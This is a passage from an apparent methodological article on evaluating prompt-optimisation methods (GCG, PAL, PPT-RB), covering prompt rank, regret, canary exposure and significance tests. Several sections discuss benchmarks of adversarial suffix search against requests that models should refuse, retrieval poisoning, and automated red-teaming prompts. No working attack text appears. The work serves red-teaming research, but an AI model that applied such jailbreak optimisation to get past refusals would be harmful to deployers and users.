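On the 60% target, PPT-RB's prompts had rank 11 on every seed and GCG's had a mean rank of 4, yet both methods scored −0.08. In the counting model, all fifteen prompts with four ones have the same J, −0.081, which is the best available. The trained transformer has a single layer and no information about token positions, so its score can depend only on the number of ones and the last bit. Its scores can therefore differ between the ten of these prompts that end in 1 and the five that end in 0. Baker and colleagues count prompts as tied only if their scores are within 0.00001 of each other, so a small difference is enough to put the five prompts behind the other ten, at rank 11.

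This account fits the results, since seven GCG runs at rank 1 and three at rank 11 would give exactly the reported mean of 4.0 and standard error of 1.53. PPT-RB therefore seems to have found the right number of ones every time and dropped ten places because of the last bit. A slightly looser rule for ties might have given both methods rank 1.

A prompt can also rank highly and still be much worse than the best one. Under the urn's ideal rule, the prompt 101011 is tied for rank 2 of 64 on brackets, but its regret is 0.24, and it succeeds only 58% as often as the best prompt. Readers need the score and the regret as well as the rank to judge whether a difference matters.

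Mean ranks can also mislead. Plain PPT had a mean rank of 4.3 on the urn's bracket target, with a standard error of 3.30. Nine seeds at rank 1 and one at rank 34 produce exactly these figures, and no run had a rank near 4.

### Why an exhaustive search can miss the best prompt

Scoring every prompt gives the right ranking only if the scores are exact. Wenliang and colleagues scored every prompt up to a length limit, as Baker and colleagues did, but estimated each score from a finite set of example sequences, as a tester with a real task would. They then checked how often the top-scoring prompt was the theoretically best one.

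One of their cases, described in the first section, is an ideal predictor for a 20% coin and a 70% coin, where the best prompt for predicting the 70% coin is all heads. Suppose the search covers every prompt of up to five flips and scores each by how well the predictor then forecasts single example flips of the 70% coin. The predictor gives heads a probability of 0.6990 after five heads and 0.6967 after four. The five-head prompt scores higher only if more than about 69.8% of the example flips are heads, which happens 57% of the time with 1,000 flips and 68% of the time with 10,000. If prompts can have ten flips, the best two are so close that the search picks the right one only about half the time, whether it uses 1,000 or 10,000 example flips.

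Choosing the wrong one of these prompts barely worsens prediction, but it matters to anyone who tries to interpret the chosen prompt. Wenliang and colleagues found flat regions like this in several settings, and in some of them more data made the search less likely to return the best prompt. They found a similar problem with movie reviews and prompts written by a language model. With 250 reviews, the search rarely identified the best prompt, and it needed about 1,700 to do so half the time.

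Intuition is also a poor guide to the best prompt. For forecasting one flip of a 60% coin, which was not used in the predictor's training, the predictor's formula shows that the best prompt of up to five flips has two heads and a tail, and the best of up to ten has five heads and five tails. One might have expected 60% heads. Both prompts work because they leave close to 20% of the weight on the 20% coin and the rest on the 70% coin, and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have favoured short prompts partly because they searched the longer ones less thoroughly.

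They also tested the common advice to show the model examples of expert behaviour. The task was to choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. The prompt showed eight choices and their rewards, and the predictor had learned from players of varying skill. Expert demonstrations earned less than the best prompts, which explored little and mostly stayed with the better machine, and less even than a handwritten prompt that did no exploring. Finding the best prompts was hard here too, and the search succeeded about 80% of the time with 100,000 simulated games per prompt.

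Regret compares a prompt only with other prompts, so a model given a prompt with zero regret may still do the task poorly. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) argues that a prompt can in theory make an ideal predictor optimal for a task that its training covered, but that other tasks may require changing the model's weights.

### When there are too many prompts to list

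Baker and colleagues report no ranks or regrets for 50-bit prompts, because there are about 10^15 of them and scoring them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

A model's structure sometimes makes it possible to rank all prompts without scoring each one. The one-layer transformer's score depends only on the number of ones and the last bit, so scoring 100 well-chosen prompts would be enough to rank all 10^15. Ordinary language models have no such shortcut, so testers have to use substitutes for a full ranking.

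One substitute is a percentile among random prompts. A tester scores a random sample of allowed prompts and reports what share the found prompt beats. If none of 300 random prompts does better, the found prompt is in the top 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. But the top 1% of 10^15 prompts still contains 10^13 prompts, and random prompts are easy to beat. In the counting model with the target 1111, a 50-bit prompt with 40 ones beats or ties with 99.9997% of all prompts. Its J is still only 0.41, compared with 0.96 for the best prompt, and about 3.2 billion prompts are better.

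A known good prompt is a harder standard. If a reference prompt scores higher than the found one, the difference is a lower limit on the regret. The 50-bit alternating prompt should score about 0.93 on the urn's bracket target if the trained model follows its ideal rule as closely at 50 bits as it seems to at six. In that case, GCG's prompt, which won at that length with 0.61, was also far from the best, with a regret of at least 0.3. Beating a reference proves much less, since better prompts may exist.

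### Ranking the target among possible outputs

Instead of ranking the prompt, a tester can hold it fixed and rank the target against the other outputs the model could have produced. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used this idea to measure memorisation. They inserted a random secret, called a canary, into the training data and compared its probability under the trained model with those of all the other secrets they might have inserted. With R possible secrets, they define

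exposure = log₂ R − log₂ (rank of the canary)

In one test, the canary was "The random number is 281265017", one of a billion possibilities. It ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked possibility. Ranking first gives the maximum exposure, which is about 30 here.

A tester can estimate exposure without listing every candidate, because it equals −log₂ of the share of random candidates that are at least as probable as the canary. If none of 1,000 random candidates is at least as probable as the canary, the tester can conclude only that exposure is at least about 8.4, at 95% confidence. To estimate higher values, Carlini and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the candidates' log-probabilities and extrapolate it. The curve matched a million sampled candidates well, but the extrapolated exposure has no upper limit, so it can exceed the true maximum. A tester could fit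 a similar curve to the scores of random prompts, but the best prompts may follow a different pattern from typical ones.

A phrase can rank high among the candidates and still be an unlikely output. In a test on Google's Smart Compose, which suggests text in emails, a canary that appeared 10,000 times in the training data had an exposure of 10. This means that about one candidate in 1,000 ranks as high. It doesn't show how much more probable the canary is than a random phrase, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as 1,000 times more likely. They note that the canary was still not a very likely output.

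A model may not generate the target even when the target ranks first among all candidates. The canary with a billion candidates began with 2, but the most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding didn't produce the canary. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore ranks each secret four-digit code among all 10,000 possibilities and separately measures whether the model generates it.

Prompt rank and target rank can move in opposite directions. In the counting model, the best six-bit prompts for brackets have three ones. They give the string 0011 a probability of 0.049, and ten of the 16 outputs are more probable. A prompt with four ones lowers the probability to 0.043, but only five outputs are more probable. Optimising for the target's rank would therefore select the prompt with four ones, even though it is the worse prompt.

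With greedy decoding and a one-token target, first place does amount to success. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, call a target reachable if some prompt of at most k tokens, placed before a given text, makes it the most probable next token. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of texts and targets if at most a share ε of the targets is unreachable. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens, using GCG for those of four or more, and tested three kinds of target on passages from Wikipedia:

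| Target token | Reached on Falcon-7b |
|---|---|
| The true next token | 97% |
| One of the 75 most probable tokens | 89% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole probability ranking | 46% |

Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least probable tokens the most probable. Among the tokens that the search reached, the original rank had little relation to the prompt length needed. The original rank did seem to affect whether the search succeeded, since its success rate fell from 89% to 46% when the targets included improbable tokens.

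Bhargava and colleagues point out that these percentages are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also prove an upper limit on what a prompt can do, but only for a single attention layer (the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens), not for a whole model. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output beyond a certain distance from the desired direction, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. This threshold grows in proportion to k.

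Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate what is reachable by drawing inputs at random instead of optimising them. If the possible outputs fall into N groups, then

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

random inputs are enough to see every group that has a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ. For 16 outputs, p = 0.01 and 95% confidence, m is 574. The guarantee makes no assumptions about the model, but it depends on how the tester draws the inputs. An output that never appears probably has a probability below 0.01 under those inputs, and an optimised prompt might still produce it.

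This affects how to read claims that a model cannot produce something. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports that when users spent five turns correcting the formality of Gemma3-4B's text, most of the possible range was "provably-not-reachable". If that label rests on the same kind of sampling, it covers only the corrections the testers were likely to draw, and a prompt search could still find exceptions.

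## Comparing methods across seeds and target families

One optimiser can beat another on one target and lose to it on the next, and some of these results are due to chance. An overall comparison has to combine many runs, and how it combines them can affect both which optimiser ranks higher and how certain that ranking appears.

### Why raw scores do not average well

Baker and colleagues tested GCG and PPT-RB, a version of their Posterior Prefix Tuning, on nine closely related targets for the urn model. Each target is a source that repeats its last token with probability r, and an output's utility is the logarithm of its probability under that source. With six-bit prompts, GCG scores between −2.0 and −2.5 on eight of the targets and −24.1 on the ninth, where r = 1.

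Over all nine targets, GCG averages −4.68 and PPT-RB averages −2.76, a lead of 1.92 for PPT-RB. Without the ninth target, the lead falls to 0.48, so that target accounts for 78% of the total difference.

The size of that one score is also largely arbitrary. A source with r = 1 never switches tokens, so any output with a switch has probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The reported scores are finite, so the software must have replaced zero with a small positive floor. The scores fit a floor of about 10^-13, with which each expected switch lowers the score by about 30. A floor of 10^-6 would have given GCG about −11 on this target and cut PPT-RB's average lead from 1.92 to 1.1.

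Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argues against such averages in general, because scores from different tasks may not be comparable and one extreme result can outweigh fair results everywhere else. He allows averaging for closely related problems, but the nine targets here are very closely related and one of them still dominates. Mixing target families makes this worse because their utilities have different ranges. The frequency utility −(f − q)² is never below −1, so even a complete failure on a frequency target would barely change an average that includes these log-probabilities.

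### Method ranks

Method rank avoids the problem of units by ordering the methods within each task. The best method gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, with tied methods sharing the average of their places. A method's mean rank is the average of its ranks over all tasks. Method rank differs from prompt rank, which places one prompt among all the allowed prompts.

The table gives scores for five of the urn targets with 50-bit prompts, with method ranks in brackets:

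| Target | GCG | PPT-RB | PPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source that repeats 10% of the time | −1.48 (3) | −0.61 (1) | −0.65 (2) |
| Source that always repeats | −17.75 (3) | −1.50 (1.5) | −1.50 (1.5) |
| Random source 0 | −1.76 (1) | −1.94 (2) | −2.01 (3) |
| Random source 4 | −2.72 (3) | −0.64 (1) | −1.33 (2) |
| Random source 8 | −2.13 (1) | −2.22 (3) | −2.21 (2) |
| Mean | −5.17 (2.2) | −1.38 (1.7) | −1.54 (2.1) |

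GCG is far behind by mean score but almost level with PPT by mean rank, because the −17.75 counts as only one last place in the ranking.

Ranks achieve this by discarding the size of every difference. PPT-RB takes third place on random source 8 by a margin of 0.01, and GCG takes third place on random source 4 by a margin of 1.39, but both count the same. Mean ranks alone don't show whether the winner is slightly or much better on most tasks.

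A method's mean rank is 1 plus the average number of rivals that beat it, with a tie counting as half. GCG's mean rank of 2.2 means that, on average, 1.2 of its two rivals beat it on a target. A method's mean rank therefore depends on which rivals are in the table. Without PPT, the mean ranks would be 1.6 for GCG and 1.4 for PPT-RB, so the gap between them would shrink from 0.5 to 0.2 even though neither method's results had changed.

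### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

The Friedman test asks whether the mean ranks differ by more than chance would produce if all the methods were equally good. With k methods, N tasks and mean ranks R_j, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [Σ_j R_j² − k(k + 1)² / 4]

and a large value is evidence that the methods differ. In the table above, k = 3 and N = 5, so the statistic is 5 × (12.14 − 12) = 0.7. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a value at least this large about 70% of the time. The approximation behind that percentage is rough for five tasks, but the conclusion that five tasks show nothing is safe.

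A significant Friedman result shows only that some methods differ. The Nemenyi test then compares every pair. It declares two methods different if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where q allows for the number of pairs. For 14 methods and a 5% error rate over all 91 pairs, q is 3.354.

The result of this formula depends mostly on N, and the formula assumes that the N tasks are independent. Demšar states that the sample size is the number of data sets. Repeated runs on one data set make its score more reliable but do not increase the sample size.

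### A ranking of 14 optimisers

Ben-Tov and Sharif used these tests in a large controlled comparison. They ran 14 optimisers on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. They tested every model on the same 15 requests that it should refuse, with three seeds per request, for a total of 180 tasks and 2,520 runs. Each run searched for a 20-token suffix from a random start, with a limit of 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, roughly the compute used by one standard GCG run on these models. They ranked the optimisers on each task by the lowest loss reached during the run.

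Three variants of GCG stand out along with GCG itself:

| Optimiser | Difference from GCG | Mean rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Samples candidates differently | about 3 |
| MAC | Carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps | about 3.5 |
| GCG | – | about 4.5 |
| RAL | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient | about 5 |

On an average task, then, about two of PAL's 13 rivals beat it, compared with three or four for GCG.

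RAL's random shortlist came close to GCG's gradient-based one at equal computation, which bears on whether GCG needs its gradient. But RAL scores 32 candidates per step and GCG scores 512, so RAL takes many more steps within the budget, and the comparison does not isolate the gradient's effect.

Ben-Tov and Sharif report a critical difference of 1.48 and conclude that PAL significantly outperforms GCG. The formula gives 1.48 when N = 180:

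3.354 × √(14 × 15 / (6 × 180)) = 1.48

This treats three seeds on the same request and model as three independent tasks. If one optimiser suits a particular request, it will tend to win on all three seeds. Counting each pair of model and request once gives N = 60 and a critical difference of 2.56. PAL's leads over GCG (about 1.5 ranks) and RAL (about two ranks) are both smaller than that, so neither is significant any longer.

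Larger differences between methods remain significant with 60 tasks instead of 180. The Friedman statistic is 1,468 with 180 tasks and would be 489 with 60 tasks and the same mean ranks, far above the significance threshold of 22.4. HotFlip, which changes one token at a time using only the gradient, ranked last. The mean ranks of the 14 methods add up to 105, and the four leaders account for about 16 of that, so the other ten average 8.9. As the worst of those ten, HotFlip has a mean rank of at least 8.9, which is at least 3.9 behind each of the leaders.

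The critical difference of 2.56 is probably too strict, since an average of three seeds is less noisy than one run. The proper calculation would average the losses over seeds, rank the methods again and use N = 60. Anyone can do this with the results of every run, which Ben-Tov and Sharif have published. A stricter test may also be justified, because all four models received the same 15 requests. If the results for a request are similar across models, N is closer to 15 and the critical difference is closer to 5.1.

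Someone who only wants to know whether new methods beat GCG can use a less demanding test. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* recounts Demšar's argument that researchers usually want to show that a new method beats existing ones, so they should compare methods with one baseline instead of comparing all pairs. This reduces the number of comparisons from 91 to 13, and the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests then gives a critical difference of about 2.2 at N = 60, which is still larger than PAL's lead.

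### How far the ranking carries over

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison in a second domain, where the optimiser adds 30 tokens to a passage so that a search system will retrieve it. They used four embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, with eight topics and three seeds. PAL, MAC and GCG again led, with mean ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14. The gap of 0.83 between PAL and GCG is well below the critical difference of 2.03, even if all 96 runs are treated as independent. The second domain therefore supports the finding that these three methods lead, but not that PAL is better than GCG.

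The mean ranks in the two domains have a rank correlation of 0.94, and the correlation between loss and judged success is 0.90. Both are high mostly because the same weak methods rank low each time, so neither is good evidence about the order of the top methods. With 14 methods, reversing only the top four would still leave a rank correlation of 0.96.

The ranking of methods also depends on the budget. Its correlation with the final ranking is 0.98 at a third of the full budget and 0.91 at a tenth. It falls to 0.58 at a thirtieth, because methods such as BEAST reach a fairly low loss quickly and then stop improving. PAL ranked first and HotFlip last at every budget.

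The project also shows how much results can differ when the method is the same. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two independently written implementations of GCG with the same settings and starting prompts on 45 tasks. The average losses were 0.597 and 0.633, and one implementation won 25 of the 45 tasks. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 55% of the time. Experimenters can include such a duplicate in their own comparisons to measure this difference.

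### When a new competitor changes the old results

A method's mean rank can change when another method is added to the comparison. Ben-Tov and Sharif combined PAL's sampling with MAC's use of earlier gradients to make a fifteenth optimiser, McPAL. In the second domain, adding McPAL worsened PAL's mean rank from 2.31 to 2.94. PAL's rank increases by 1 on each task where McPAL beats it, so the rise of 0.63 implies that McPAL won on about 60 of the 96 tasks.

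The Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between McPAL and PAL, since their mean ranks differ by 0.67 and the critical difference is 2.19. A sign test, which uses only the number of wins, gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 for McPAL's 60 wins in 96 runs. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this uneven if neither method is better. Here too, counting seeds as independent makes a large difference. If the 96 runs amount to only 32 separate tests and McPAL won 20 of them, the p-value is about 0.2.

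Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, criticise following a Friedman test with pairwise comparisons of mean ranks, because the result of comparing two methods can depend on which other methods are in the experiment. Testing the two methods directly avoids this. One option, listed in Real Statistics' *Friedman test post hoc analysis*, is to run a signed-rank test on each pair and then correct for the number of pairs.

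The signed-rank test, which Demšar recommends for comparing two methods, partly accounts for the size of the differences between them. It ranks the differences by magnitude, then sums the ranks of the wins and losses separately. In Baker and colleagues' urn experiments with 50-bit prompts, PPT-RB beats GCG on eight of the ten randomly generated target sources. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.11. The signed-rank test gives 0.03 because the two losses, 0.09 and 0.18, are the second and fourth smallest differences. Neither test measures how large PPT-RB's advantage is.

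### Why nine targets can be two tests

Even separate targets may not be separate tests. The nine repeating sources at the start of this section show this exactly.

Let R be the number of repeats in a four-token output, counting the first token as a repeat if it matches the last token of the prompt. Under a source that repeats with probability r, the output's log-probability is R × log r + (4 − R) × log(1 − r). Averaging over outputs gives the score of prompt z:

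J(z) = 4 log(1 − r) + E[R | z] × log(r / (1 − r))

The prompt affects this score only through E[R | z], the expected number of repeats. When r is above 0.5, log(r / (1 − r)) is positive, so a prompt with more expected repeats scores higher. Changing r from 0.6 to 0.9 widens the gaps between scores but doesn't change how the prompts rank. When r is below 0.5, the logarithm is negative and the ranking reverses. The nine targets therefore contain only two search problems, finding the prompt with the most expected repeats and finding the one with the fewest.

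Baker and colleagues' six-bit results for GCG bear this out. The third column comes from solving the formula for E[R]:

| r | GCG's mean score | Expected repeats implied | GCG's mean prompt rank (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.51 | 0.95 | 4.9 (1.76) |
| 0.2 | −2.21 | 0.95 | 4.9 (1.76) |
| 0.3 | −2.23 | 0.95 | 4.9 (1.76) |
| 0.4 | −2.43 | 0.95 | 4.9 (1.76) |
| 0.6 | −2.37 | 3.2 | 11.0 (3.52) |
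| 0.7 | −2.11 | 3.2 | 11.0 (3.52) |
| 0.8 | −2.01 | 3.2 | 11.0 (3.52) |
| 0.9 | −2.19 | 3.2 | 11.0 (3.52) |
| 1.0 | −24.10 | – | 11.0 (3.52) |

The nine rows appear to contain fewer than nine separate results. Their scores vary, but the prompt ranks and even the ranks' standard errors repeat exactly. GCG chooses each step by comparing scores, so it follows the same path from the same start for any two targets that order all prompts alike. The ten seeds almost certainly ended on the same ten prompts for every r above 0.5, and on another ten for every r below it.

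PPT-RB scores higher than GCG on all nine targets. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.004 if the targets count as nine independent tests, but 0.5 if they count as two, which is the smallest value two tests can produce. The ten seeds still provide real evidence, but only about two problems.

The same argument reduces the eight reverse cross-entropy targets on the Beta–Bernoulli model to two, with the expected number of ones in place of repeats. The eleven frequency targets overlap less completely. Expanding the square gives

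J(z) = −E[f²] + 2q × E[f] − q²

so two numbers for each prompt, the mean of f and the mean of f², determine its score for every q. Neighbouring values of q weight them almost equally and often select the same prompt. PPT-RB's mean prompt rank on the urn is 3.9, with a standard error of 2.90, for both q = 0 and q = 0.1.

Before comparing methods, an experimenter can check for such overlap by scoring a few hundred random prompts on every target and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 between two targets means that they rank the prompts in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in reverse order. Drawing targets at random by a stated rule is also safer than spacing them along a scale. Random targets may also resemble one another, but they are independent draws from their family, so the spread of results across them shows how much results would vary on new targets from that family.

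### A procedure for comparing two methods

The following procedure keeps targets and seeds separate:

1. Run both methods on the same targets, with the same number of seeds and the same starting prompts.
2. For each target, average each method's scores over its seeds and take the difference. If several targets give the same ordering of prompts, keep one of them.
3. Draw a new set of targets at random from the existing ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Within each drawn target, redraw the seeds in the same way. Recompute the average difference.
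4. Repeat step 3 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% interval for the average difference.
5. Do this separately for each target family.

Pairing by target removes the variation caused by some targets being harder for both methods. If a seed gives both methods the same starting prompt, the redraw in step 3 should keep the two runs together. If the same ten starting prompts are used for every target, as seems to be the case in Baker and colleagues' GCG runs, the redraw should pick one set of seeds and apply it to all the targets.

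On the ten random urn sources with 50-bit prompts, PPT-RB's average lead over GCG is 0.70. If the runs are independent and only the seeds vary, the reported standard errors give a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.80 for these ten sources. Resampling the sources as well widens the interval to about 0.3 to 1.1, which is the relevant range for new sources generated by the same rule.

This also affects how to spend a fixed number of runs. The standard error of the average difference is

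√(σ_T² / T + σ_S² / (T × S))

for T targets and S seeds per target, where σ_T is the true spread between targets and σ_S is the spread between seeds. For 45 paired runs:

| Targets × seeds | σ_T = 1, σ_S = 0.5 | σ_T = 0.5, σ_S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 9 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 15 × 3 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 45 × 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

More targets are better than more seeds in both columns, even where results vary more across seeds than across targets. Treating all 45 runs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.17 in every row, which is correct only for the last. Two or three seeds per target are still worthwhile, because one seed per target is not enough to separate variation across seeds from variation across targets.

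Intervals from resampling tend to be too narrow with fewer than about ten targets, and with two it is better to report both results. Four models are also too few to represent language models in general, so a separate result for each is more informative than an interval meant to cover all of them.

### Why each family needs its own result

A pooled result depends on how many targets the experimenter happened to include from each family. These are the wins on the urn with 50-bit prompts, taken from Baker and colleagues' tables:

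| Target family | Won by PPT-RB | Won by GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating sources | 9 | 0 |
| Random sources | 8 | 2 |
| Frequencies | 4 | 7 |
| Balanced brackets | 0 | 1 |
| All | 21 | 10 |

PPT-RB wins on 68% of the 31 targets. Counting the repeating sources as two tests lowers that to 14 of 24, or 58%, and giving each family equal weight lowers it to 54%. All three figures are correct, but each averages over a different, arbitrary mixture of targets, so the separate rows are more useful. PPT-RB is the better choice for imitating a source, and GCG is slightly better on frequencies. The bracket scores are far apart (0.61 against 0.01), but they come from a single target.

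### Reporting the best seed

Some experimenters run several seeds and report only the best. If a method succeeds on 20% of seeds, the chance that at least one of ten seeds succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A reader who mistakes the 89% for the success rate of a single run will overestimate that rate by a factor of more than four.

Best-of-seeds success is a valid quantity to estimate for a tester who will run ten searches and keep the best prompt. The reported compute must then include all ten runs, which is 3 × 10^18 FLOPs at 3 × 10^17 per run. A competing method should also get ten runs, or one run that is ten times as long. A tester who can recognise success and stops at the first successful run needs about 4.5 runs on average, with a limit of ten.

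The best seed also favours erratic methods. Suppose a steady method always finds a prompt with success probability 0.30, while an erratic one finds a prompt with 0.90 on 20% of seeds and 0.05 on the rest:

| Seeds run | Steady method | Erratic method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The order reverses once each method gets two seeds. These figures assume that the tester can compute each prompt's success probability exactly. If the tester instead chooses the seed using sampled outputs, the chosen prompt needs fresh samples, as does any other prompt selected for its high score.

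Choosing the single best seed for a whole table is a milder version of the same practice. If a method has a 20% chance on each of 20 targets and the outcomes are independent, the best of ten seeds will succeed on 34% of the targets on average. That is neither the success rate of a single run nor the rate from taking the best of ten runs on each target, and it should not appear as the method's success rate.

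Ten seeds are also too few to measure best-of-ten success. If two of ten seeds succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate per seed runs from 2.5% to 56%. The corresponding interval for best-of-ten success runs from 23% to more than 99.9%.

### What a mean success rate conceals

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's success rate separately, which gave them a full distribution rather than a single average. They had GPT-4o write 384 prompts meant to make a test application misbehave, and sent each one to the application 50 times at temperature 1. GPT-4o also served as the application and the judge. Most studies would have sent each prompt once and reported the share that worked.

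Many prompts almost never worked and another group worked fairly often, so the success rates did not cluster around their mean. Freenor and colleagues suggest describing such a distribution with a mixture of beta distributions, one for each peak. Sampling noise explains part of the spread, but it is too small to produce two separate groups. If every prompt had a true success rate of 20%, rates measured from 50 tries would have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points.

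Two sets of prompts with the same mean can behave very differently:

| Quantity | Every prompt works 10% of the time | One prompt in ten always works |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 10% | 10% |
| At least one success in ten tries of one random prompt | 65% | 10% |
| At least one success from ten different prompts, one try each | 65% | 65% |
| Chance that a prompt that worked once works again | 10% | 100% |

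Freenor and colleagues argue that, of two distributions with the same mean, the one with more prompts at the high end makes success easier to discover. The table shows that this depends on what the tester does. A tester who repeats one random prompt does better with the even set, because best-of-n success favours evenness across targets, while one who tries different prompts, then reuses whatever worked, does better with the uneven set.

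The 19,200 tries are not independent, because they come from 384 prompts tried 50 times each. If the prompts' true success rates have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of the mean is 1.3 points, mostly because of the choice of prompts. Treating all the tries as independent would understate it as 0.3 points. The prompts here correspond to targets in a comparison of optimisers, and the 50 tries on each prompt correspond to seeds.

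Freenor and colleagues also used the measured rates to improve the instructions for the model that writes the prompts. They picked pairs of similar prompts with very different success rates and asked a language model what the better ones had in common. This raised the mean success rate more than the same procedure did with one try per prompt. But measuring the rates takes 50 times as many tries, so the comparison does not show that repeating prompts is the best use of a fixed budget.

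A histogram of success probabilities over seeds would be similarly useful for a prompt optimiser. For the erratic method in the earlier table, it would show that one in five runs finds an excellent prompt and the rest find almost nothing, so restarting the method is likely to help. The means alone, 0.30 for the steady method and 0.22 for the erratic one, suggest two mediocre methods of similar quality.
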